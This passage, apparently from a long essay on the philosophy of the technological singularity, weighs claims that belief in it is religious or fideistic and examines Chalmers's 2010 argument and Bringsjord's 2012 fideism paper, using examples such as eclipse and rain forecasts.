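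He had less patience with the argument about identity, which he called "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity is vague in real life and that strict logical rules don't suit it. His own personality had changed a great deal since he was five, but he was still the same person because a recognisable body and personality had existed continuously. A simulation that a machine builds decades after someone's death lacks that continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings. Gradually replacing parts of a living body with electronics might preserve the continuity.

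This is a good reason to doubt resurrection by simulation, but it is less useful for questions about copying. A vague idea of identity works in daily life because people don't split in two. If engineers replaced a woman's neurons one by one and then duplicated the resulting machine, both machines would be continuous with her, and her bank would still need to know which one owned the account.

Proudfoot explains the appeal of digital immortality with terror management theory, a theory from social psychology. According to this theory, creatures that want to live and know they will die would be in constant terror, so people calm themselves by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who keep them safe. Kurzweil's life fits the theory well. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says that Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at 57, that Kurzweil spent time after college thinking about how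 to bring back the dead, and that he is now certain his father will return. Proudfoot says in a footnote that such explanations do not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than they falsify the claims of religion.

### How much carries over to superintelligence

Most of Proudfoot's chapter could be right even if an intelligence explosion happened. She says that Kurzweil's predictions about technology and neuroscience might be broadly accurate and still not justify his forecast of immortal software people. The duplication problem arises only for someone who hopes to survive as a machine. Two computers running copies of the same chess program both play chess, regardless of which copy is the original.

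Proudfoot objects that people often predict human-level AI from expected increases in computing power alone, although Moore's projections give no reason to think that machines will think faster at the same rate. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, and it doesn't depend on comparing Kurzweil to a prophet. She also reports that some AI researchers found his claims harmful to their field. One of them, Drew McDermott, wrote in 2006 that he wished Kurzweil "would stop writing these books!"

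Tipler expects superhuman machines to resurrect us partly from a sense of obligation, since we are their "ultimate parents". Proudfoot answers that they might feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes, and that guessing their wishes is as hard as guessing God's. Her objection applies equally to people who are sure that such machines would want to harm us, unless their argument doesn't depend on machines having human feelings. It doesn't address whether a superintelligence will exist.

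Terror management theory is the explanation of religion that applies least well to belief in the singularity. The idea of an intelligence explosion does not include eternal life, and some people who expect one fear that it will kill them.

### The comparison since 2017

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, based his version of the comparison on evidence. In a 2017 essay for the magazine, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", he listed five assumptions behind the fear that superhuman AI will take over:

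- AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
- It will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
- People can reproduce human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can grow without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

He thought that none of these was supported by evidence, and concluded that the belief was closer to a religious myth than to a forecast. He would therefore have to withdraw the religious label if good evidence turned up. Some of his assumptions are also stronger than an intelligence explosion requires. Chalmers and Kurzweil both accept that physics sets a limit, and a machine could be very good at designing machines without thinking as people do.

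*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, applies the comparison to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meaning a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. Heaven writes that every age has people with "an unshakeable faith" that something huge is about to happen. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, told him that popular ideas of AGI involve a kind of magical thinking also found in conspiracy theories. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told him that computers and the Internet already existed when people called them the future, whereas AGI did not. That is a reasonable warning to investors, but no invention exists before someone builds it. Heaven's comparison also depends on his judgment that a smarter-than-human machine is "a dream, unmoored from reality". He says the parallels with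 conspiracy thinking stand out once you see that, so a reader who thinks such a machine is possible has no reason to see them the same way.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made a political argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema. He says that the early theorists around Yudkowsky wrote something like medieval theology, brilliant but out of touch with how engineers were building AI. He grants that they clarified questions about control and long-term risk. His main complaint is about company leaders who act as prophets. He says they keep the arrival of AGI five to twenty years away, near enough to attract investment and far enough to postpone accountability. He adds that the prophecy fulfils itself because money and researchers follow it. If so, that may be bad for democracy, but it doesn't make the forecast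 less accurate. O'Sullivan says his proposals for democratic control don't depend on whether AGI arrives.

In the Washington Post essay *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) compares the leading AI companies to feuding sects whose founders share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence". (Millenarians expect a sudden, total transformation of the world.) Shullenberger thinks the technology industry used to supply means and now pursues ultimate ends. His example is the interim meaning of life that Yudkowsky offered as a teenager. This is good evidence about what some people in AI have valued, but valuing something religiously doesn't make it imaginary, since people have also worshipped real things such as the sun.

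Kelly returned to the subject in September 2026, in an interview with the historian Nils Gilman. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) introduces him as someone who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. That week the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing the AI industry of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, supported him and put the odds of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman agreed with a critic who thought the number had no basis. If so, Clifford's complaint applies, as it would to an invented number about interest rates. People also don't usually express religious certainty as odds.

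Two months later, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) described hearing Elon Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn at first took this for an economic forecast, then decided that there was no particular reason to expect it and that Musk was offering a vision of paradise while also selling something. He may be right about Musk's motives. But anyone can check in 2036 whether shops still take money, so the philosopher Luciano Floridi's complaint that nothing could refute belief in the singularity doesn't apply to this prediction.

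### Three answers from advocates

Kurzweil and Tipler reject the charge. Tipler wrote that his theory makes "no appeal, anywhere, to faith", and Kurzweil contrasts his forecasts with traditional religions, which he thinks try to make death seem meaningful when it is simply a tragedy. Yet Kurzweil also calls his work a spiritual quest and says that the world needs a new religion. These positions are consistent, because someone can have religious hopes for an event and still predict it from data. Whether Kurzweil did so has to be checked for each claim. His forecast that the price of calculation will keep falling is clearly based on data, but his belief that his own mind can survive as a pattern is not.

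Other advocates reply that an idea's origin doesn't decide whether it is true. In 2011 the novelist Charles Stross wrote a blog post tracing singularitarian thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that this was guilt by association. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another argued that by the same logic the Enlightenment would be antisemitic, because it developed ideas from the Reformation and Luther hated Jews. Even a reader with little sympathy for transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, found the history interesting but the argument weak. Another pointed out that Stross had never said whether he thought the idea was wrong.

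The readers were describing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. Critics have continued to write such histories. Rushkoff (2018), in *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley*, blames an esoteric Russian religion, and Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) follows the historian David Noble in tracing a much longer history of mixing technology with salvation. These histories may all be accurate, but a belief's origin affects whether it is justified only when the believer has nothing else to go on. The neighbour who trusted a rhyme about a saint's day, for example, also had her rainfall records.

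*What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) draws a historical comparison with alchemy instead of religion. This is less damaging than it sounds, because physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators, even though the alchemists had bad reasons for thinking they could do it. The physicists used methods that no alchemist imagined, and the alchemists' hopes had given nobody a reason to expect their success.

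Religious transhumanists accept the comparison with religion. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, answered a writer who worried that people would take the singularity less seriously if others treated it as religion. Cannon replied that nothing is more motivating than religion for those who feel its weight. He agreed that many people, secular and religious, have a blind faith that the singularity will turn out well, and said he speaks against it. He defended a different faith, a trust that people can and should work for good outcomes and reduce the risks.

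Cannon's answer undermines the assumption that calling an idea religious is enough to discredit it. But the trust he describes is a practical attitude that a person could have without expecting an intelligence explosion. He says he doesn't necessarily count himself a believer in the singularity, depending on the definition.

### Weak evidence, and a reason to check

A resemblance to religion could still lower the probability of a singularity a little. Suppose someone thinks a singularity is as likely as not, and then learns that people describe it in religious language. People might well describe any event that large in this way, whether or not it was coming. The first atomic explosion, for example, reminded J. Robert Oppenheimer of Hindu scripture. Say the chance of finding such language is 80 percent if a singularity is coming and 95 percent if it isn't. Her odds then fall from even to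 80:95, and her probability from 50 percent to about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but for a much bigger drop she would have to assume that real events of this size rarely attract religious language.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot finds the AI apocalypse no different from earlier ones and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The failure so far of every prediction that the world would end counts against a new warning only if that warning rests on similar grounds, so a reader has to examine the grounds. Opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics too, as Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* notes, but the accusation does not change the temperature readings.

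The resemblance is more useful as a reason to look for wishful thinking. People who badly want a conclusion tend to examine the evidence for it less carefully, and Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, badly wanted this one. Wishes have the most influence where the data leave the most room for choice. Kurzweil had little room in his prices for 49 computers, but much more in predicting that brain scans would yield human-level software in time, and his hope of uploading depends on that prediction.

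One way to check whether hope explains the belief is to look at people who don't share that hope. Walsh promised nobody eternal life and still expected superhuman machines, though not an intelligence explosion, so Kurzweil's motives aren't needed to explain that expectation. Hope also can't explain the beliefs of researchers like Coxon, who think the machines may kill them. But fear can distort judgment too, and so can the comfort of dismissing a frightening prediction as religion.

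## Chalmers's argument of 2010

Hopes and fears matter less when a believer writes out the reasons step by step, because readers can check each step. Chalmers set out his argument for the singularity as premises and a conclusion, first in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and then in his 2010 article, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter called the article the first comprehensive treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still describes the argument as influential.

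### Premises, dates and defeaters

The argument uses Chalmers's labels for machines at human level (AI), above it (AI+) and far above it (AI++):

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after, on the same condition.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

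Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" meant the two periods combined, which is also roughly within centuries. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide to dates because the main thing missing was the right software. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he put its probability before 2100 at over one half.

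Chalmers deliberately defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, a ban on research, or a lack of interest. If anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is true of almost any event. A war that destroyed every laboratory would not refute the argument, but the argument would be wrong if well-funded engineers kept trying for centuries and failed because the problem was too hard. Shortages of energy or money are harder to classify, as he admits, since they might mean either that people lacked the capacity or that circumstances kept them from using it.

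Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were decisions not to proceed. Governments might forbid the research, or AI+ systems might conclude that building successors was against their interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they doubted that the American government would stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

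The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard the talk and complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them by comparison with people and mice, but still assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers therefore also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, where systems that are better at it can build systems that are better still. It also requires other abilities that people care about to improve along with that one. Excellent programmers might be no better than anyone else at making peace, so he leaves open how much else would improve.

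### Brains and evolution as evidence for AI

Chalmers's main argument for expecting AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Every other organ appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers estimated that researchers would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

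Several well-known objections to AI don't affect this argument. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since nothing in his argument requires an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle held that a simulated brain might have no mind, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He leaves open the objection that something nonphysical might move the brain in ways nobody can copy, though he thinks there is little evidence for it.

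Chalmers also argued that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Our own existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. The argument needs evidence free of this selection bias, such as signs of intelligence that evolved separately in distant relatives like the octopus.

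Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power required to rerun the evolution of nervous systems within one year. Their estimate was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had recently been improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add about fifteen powers of ten, leaving supercomputers just short of the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry of cells, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the requirement by five powers of ten or twenty-five.

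Chalmers agreed that these doubts were serious and decided that the argument from evolution should be secondary to the one from emulation. He revised his reasons in response to criticism, as Clifford's rule requires.

### From AI to AI+

Chalmers bases the step from AI to AI+ on what he calls extendible methods. A method of producing intelligence is extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Programming is different, since almost every program so far has left room for improvement. He expects the same of machine learning and of artificial evolution, in which programmers develop software through variation and selection.

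Brain emulation isn't extendible in this way, because a perfect copy of an average brain has only average intelligence. This is awkward for Chalmers, since emulation is also his best reason for expecting AI at all. He answers that emulated brains could run on faster hardware, work in large groups, or teach researchers how thinking works, which could help them find an extendible method. His answer is plausible, but it makes his estimate of "within decades" harder to justify for AI that begins as a copied brain.

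Walsh questioned Chalmers's remark that people would probably improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced AI, since progress in such algorithms had been neither quick nor easy. He noted that deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons, had recently made great advances in speech recognition, but mainly through larger networks and more data. The algorithms had not improved themselves. However, the step to AI+ doesn't require self-improvement. If engineers can get a more intelligent system by making the network larger, the method is extendible in Chalmers's sense, so Walsh's example partly supports the premise he was attacking. His observation about self-improvement is also dated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists minor cases in which AI has since helped to improve AI, including a faster way of multiplying matrices and experiments run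 by AI systems to improve other AI systems.

### From AI+ to AI++: the proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and Chalmers gives it the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system in the series must be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If every system in the series builds the next one, then

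intelligence of AIₙ ≥ intelligence of AI₀ + nδ,

and a large enough n gives AI++.

The argument depends on the premise that every system can build the next one. Chalmers supports this premise with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The table shows how the total gain changes if the thesis is true and each generation adds 10 points, and how it changes if the gains shrink.

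| Generations | Each gain is 10 | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is 10 divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.98 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | just under 20 | 51.9 |

Steps of 10, 10, 10 add up without limit, while steps of 10, 5, 2.5 never total more than 20. In the last column, the gains also shrink towards zero, yet their total eventually passes any number. But it takes 12,367 generations to reach 100, and doing that in thirty years would require more than one new machine a day. Shrinking gains therefore don't always impose a ceiling, but they can be almost as serious an obstacle to an explosion that is supposed to take decades.

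Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 percent improvement in intelligence that leads to one of 5 percent, then one of 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. If each generation instead improves by 10 percent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

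It also leaves open how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would take almost a century, which is too slow for "soon after". Chalmers fills this gap with a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Ord calls the time each pass around the feedback loop takes a neglected part of the subject. He shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chalmers's conclusion requires only a large finite rise, so short generations are enough.

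Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis itself. He points out that small differences in ability can lead to very large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing important. But Turing also built on the work of earlier mathematicians, and one example can't show that the advantage persists over dozens of generations. Thorstad later argued that Chalmers and other advocates had not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Walsh thought that AI research usually finds the easy improvements first and then slows down. Yampolskiy (2017), who defended the singularity against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, also expected improvements to become rarer and smaller after a productive early phase.

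A teacher in the audience at Berkeley illustrated the difficulty with a parody. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, presumably because pupils' brains can absorb only so much. Chalmers suggests that machine design might differ, since designers can change the machine. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about machines, while Good's wording applies equally well to teachers.

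Intelligence might also have a ceiling. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even the fastest computer can't improve on a player who never makes a mistake. He doubts that people are close to the limit in the real world but says he can't rule it out. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible level. His argument makes some improvement on human intelligence likely, but doesn't show that each generation would improve on the last by as much.

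### The 2012 symposium and McDermott's objection

As Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, tells the story, he and Chalmers agreed at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson that the talk would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret received enough invited and submitted commentaries for two issues. Chalmers counted 26 articles. About four were wholeheartedly in favour, in that they endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. (The remaining article was about consciousness.)

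People with strong opinions are more likely to write commentaries, so these numbers are not equivalent to a poll of experts. Not all the supporters relied on Chalmers's reasoning. Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that his own designs for self-improving programs were already well advanced. Chalmers doubted both arguments. Hutter agreed with essentially everything in the 2010 article, but concluded that a vast increase in computing speed would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion.

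According to Chalmers, only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with his argument in detail. One of them, Bringsjord, raised an objection from the theory of computation. Chalmers rejected it because intelligence varies enormously among systems of the same computational class. Another, Drew McDermott, called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

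Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out. Suppose δ is 10 points, and a machine that scores 110 builds one that scores 115. The new machine is more intelligent than its creator, but not by enough to count as the next member of the series. The series therefore ends there, and the premise that every member builds another is false. McDermott's shrinking steps can't make the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is still valid.

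But an argument with a false premise is unsound, so McDermott would be right if the steps did shrink in this way. The dispute is then about whether the premise is true, which the definitions can't settle. McDermott tried to cast doubt on the premise by arguing that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that one small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

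Chalmers concedes a lot by allowing for defeaters, as his exchange with one of the mild sceptics shows. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2012) objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little" and suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe people out before any singularity. Chalmers replied that he was happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. Both could be right, because Prinz was asking what will happen, while Chalmers was defending a claim about what will happen if nothing prevents it.

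### A conditional belief without a year

A person can therefore accept each of Chalmers's premises and still not expect a singularity. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that no defeater will occur. If none does, she gives AI an 80 percent chance, AI+ an 80 percent chance once there is AI, and AI++ an 80 percent chance once there is AI+. The probability of reaching AI++ without meeting a defeater is then

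0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36.

A reader can find every premise likely and still think a singularity less likely than not. Chalmers's verdict was similarly restrained. He wrote that a singularity was "certainly not out of the question" and that people should take the hypothesis very seriously, whereas I. J. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine.

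Chalmers's loose dates make his conclusion safer but harder to test. No observation in his lifetime could refute a prediction about the next few centuries. His conditional premises are easier to check, because the "within decades" period begins once human-level AI exists. If thirty or forty years then passed without AI+, even though many people were trying to build it, he would have to give up the premise or its date.

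His reasons also don't support a more exact prediction, such as Kurzweil's date of 2045. That date needs separate evidence about when the software will be ready and how quickly each generation of machines will follow the last, which Chalmers's argument doesn't provide.

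## The 2012 charge of fideism and its three grounds for belief

Chalmers said only "within centuries". Bringsjord and his co-authors found this too loose, because they wanted to judge a claim about the foreseeable future. Their fideism paper therefore discusses a proposition, S, that computing machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive on Earth within a century. They considered this limit very generous, since the dates they had collected from earlier authors, such as 2021 and 2030, were much sooner.

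S covers only the arrival of the machines, so a person who expects them by 2100 without an intelligence explosion believes S just as Kurzweil does. But the paper draws its conclusion about believers in the "machine intelligence explosion" and examines only the argument for S that Good began and Chalmers refined. Anyone who believes S for a different reason would need a separate assessment.

The authors claim that people who believe S lack the grounds that science requires, and would lack them even if the machines arrived when predicted. They don't claim that S is false. To support the charge of fideism, they define a class of events, borrow a scale for grading premises, and list three possible grounds for belief.

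### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

The class consists of events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". An event is weighty if rational people who knew it was coming would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that are still invisible, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. The paper's examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, the Second Coming, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians.

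They model the whole class on the miracles in the Christian creeds, such as the virgin birth and the Resurrection, and quote the New Testament's description of faith as being certain of what we do not see. They say they are not calling the singularity supernatural, only pointing out that it has the same three properties. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), an abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, presented an earlier version of the argument that used only the first two.

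An event can have all three properties and still be well supported. No human saw the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago and killed most dinosaurs, but geologists have excellent evidence for it, including a buried crater in Mexico and a thin layer of unusual clay found around the world. So putting the singularity in the same class as the Resurrection doesn't settle how good the evidence for the singularity is.

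The comparison with miracles is also unequal because the Christian miracles are supposed to have happened already. Believers can point to people who said they saw them, and historians can ask whether those people were reliable. Nobody can have witnessed a future event, so a believer in S would lack this kind of evidence even if her case were otherwise excellent. This puts her at a disadvantage if perception is one of the acceptable grounds.

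### Chisholm's scale

The authors grade premises on a nine-point scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The table shows the scale's upper half and midpoint, with the paper's examples.

| Grade | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" |
| Evident | A healthy, sober person sees a coffee cup in front of her |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The evidence is strong enough to convict someone of murder |
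| Probable | The accused probably did it, but a jury should not convict |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would not bet either way |

Four negative grades continue down from counterbalanced to certainly false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains that he defined these grades by asking whether it is most reasonable for a person with given evidence to accept a claim, deny it, or withhold judgment. The grades are not probabilities. A claim is beyond reasonable doubt for that person if accepting it is more reasonable than withholding judgment. Such a claim is also evident if the only claims more reasonable to accept are claims that are certain, and it is certain if no claim is more reasonable to accept. Below "beyond reasonable doubt" Chisholm had two grades, "acceptable" and "having some presumption in its favour", where the fideism paper has only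 "probable".

One of Chisholm's own examples is a forecast. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so it is more reasonable to think that he will be there on 5 October five years from now than to think that he won't. But too much could change in five years, so it is most reasonable to withhold judgment, and the claim has only some presumption in its favour.

Chisholm rated another claim higher. Suppose you saw the President in Washington yesterday and know that he spends most of his time there. Chisholm thought it beyond reasonable doubt that the President is there today, which means that you ought to believe it. You can't see him today, and your evidence doesn't logically guarantee that he is still there. A claim can therefore earn a high grade on Chisholm's scale without present perception or deductive proof. The fideism paper added those requirements.

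### Rationalism, empiricism and fideism

The paper recognises three grounds for believing that a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event has happened or will happen:

- **Rationalism** requires a deductive argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Every premise must be at least probable.
- **Empiricism** requires direct perception, with normal senses, of the being or event in question. A deductive argument may then extend what the person perceived.
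- **Fideism** is the view that one ought to believe the claim despite having little or no evidence for it.

Rationalism has three forms: strong rationalists want a proof from premises that are all certain, moderate rationalists want premises that are at least evident, and weak rationalists accept premises that are probable. The authors describe themselves as strong rationalists.

They also restate fideism in terms of arguments. A belief is fideistic if every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced (as likely to be false as true) or worse. The "bravest" fideists believe outright contradictions. Their example is Kierkegaard, whom they read as recommending the belief that Abraham was obliged both to kill his son Isaac and not to kill him. The most "timid" fideists rely only on a counterbalanced premise.

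The authors then argue by elimination that belief in the singularity is fideistic if it has neither a rationalist nor an empiricist ground. This is valid only if the three grounds cover every possibility, and as defined they don't. For example, a doctor who has observed that nearly all patients with certain symptoms recover may expect a new patient with those symptoms to recover. Her premises may all be evident, but they don't guarantee her conclusion, so she has no deductive argument. She also can't perceive a recovery that hasn't happened. Yet none of her premises is counterbalanced, so she isn't a fideist by the paper's test either. A recovery is too ordinary to be the kind of event the paper covers, but people reason in the same way about extraordinary events.

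Even the religious examples in "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" fit its definitions badly. The paper cites William Paley as a rationalist about miracles, and Gary Habermas and Richard Swinburne as empiricists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*, which the paper recommends in an earlier edition, describes their methods differently. Paley did not put his argument in deductive form, although later logicians did, and according to the encyclopedia, serious modern writers rarely offer deductive arguments for miracles. Habermas starts from facts that he thinks nearly all scholars accept, such as the crucifixion and the disciples' reports of seeing Jesus afterwards, and argues that a resurrection explains them best. Swinburne uses Bayes's rule to weigh the evidence. If Habermas and Swinburne count as empiricists without having seen a miracle, the paper is applying its definition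 loosely, and a forecaster can fairly ask for the same treatment.

### An eclipse in 2045

Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse to cross the United States on 12 August 2045, in the same year that Kurzweil predicts the singularity. An eclipse is not a weighty matter, but almost nobody doubts this forecast, so a sensible standard of evidence should accept it.

The forecast fails as empiricism. Astronomers can see the Sun and the Moon today, but nobody can see an eclipse that is almost nineteen years away. It does better as rationalism, because the astronomers' reasoning can take a deductive form:

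1. The Sun, the Earth and the Moon have certain measured positions and speeds.
2. They move according to known laws.
3. Nothing large will disturb them before August 2045.
4. So the Moon's shadow will cross the United States on 12 August.

If the first three statements are true and the astronomers have calculated correctly, the fourth must also be true. But the second statement covers all times and places, and the third is itself a prediction, so nobody perceives either to be true. On the authors' scale, a claim is usually evident because someone perceives it to be true, so these two are at best beyond reasonable doubt.

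One of the safest forecasts in science therefore counts only as weak rationalism, not moderate, along with arguments from barely probable premises. Under the strong rationalism that the authors favour, nobody would be allowed to believe the forecast, since its premises would have to be as certain as 1 = 1. Limiting the rule to weighty events, as the authors could say they intended, would not solve the problem. Astronomers would use the same reasoning to predict, say, that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2080, and people would be foolish to ignore them on the grounds that the laws of motion are less certain than arithmetic.

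### A 70 percent chance of rain

A rain forecast is harder to fit into the scheme because it isn't a deduction. If it rained on 70 percent of past days with weather like today's, that is a good reason to expect rain tomorrow, but tomorrow could still be dry even if the records are perfectly accurate.

The philosopher John Pollock, who studied this kind of reasoning for decades, calls it the statistical syllogism in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). If more than half of the things of one kind have some property, then learning that something is of that kind is a reason to think it has the property. The reason is stronger when the proportion is higher, and further information can overturn it. For example, a forecaster who learns that a dry wind has set in should look up how often it rained on days with such a wind.

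Bringsjord and his co-authors write that any sensible theory of knowledge would lead to their verdict on believers, and they name Pollock's as an example. But Pollock counts the rain records as a legitimate reason even though no deduction connects them to tomorrow's weather. So not all sensible theories require every argument to be deductive.

The forecaster can easily turn her reasoning into a deduction by saying that if the weather looks like this, it will rain the next day; that the weather does look like this; and that it will therefore rain tomorrow. The conclusion follows, and the only doubtful part is the first premise, which is probable. Pollock points out that people can rewrite any argument of this sort in the same way. Rewriting it gives the forecaster no new evidence and only moves her uncertainty from the reasoning into a premise.

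This is a problem for the paper's definition of rationalism. If the definition doesn't allow such rewriting, it excludes ordinary weather forecasts along with the singularity. If it does, the requirement of deduction excludes almost nothing, and only the probability of the premises matters.

Selmer Bringsjord and Bello, two of the three authors, later worked on a logic that could accept the forecast as it stands. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024), they and their colleagues argue that deductive logic alone can't settle a disagreement between Alice, who sees a blue cube on a table, and Bob, who sees an orange sphere there. Their system grades beliefs on an eleven-point scale of likelihood and revises them as evidence arrives. In one simulation, a program received reports from two drones and a ground radar about men working on a device that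 might be a bomb. It first rated the threat as counterbalanced, then as more likely than not after the radar detected the men around the device, and finally as unlikely when a drone got a clear view of a car engine.

The charge of fideism applies to people who say that the machines will come, not to someone who gives S a 40 percent chance. That person doesn't believe S, just as someone who sees a 40 percent chance of rain doesn't believe that it will rain.

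### The weakest link

In a footnote, the authors state a "weakest-link principle", which holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step of reasoning. In the main text they apply the idea to premises as well, so a single counterbalanced premise is enough to make a belief fideistic, even if all the other premises are certain.

Probability works differently. As with Chalmers's premises, one has to multiply the chances of successive stages. If a prediction requires three stages, each with a 70 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is

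0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

For the prediction to be more likely than not, *p*³ must be greater than 0.5, so the chance at each stage, *p*, must be above about 0.79. The table compares the two methods, with the grade "probable" roughly translated as any chance above one half.

| Chance of each stage | Weakest link | Chance of all three | Verdict under the paper's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 | Weak rationalism |
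| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | Weak rationalism |
| 0.5, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | Fideism |

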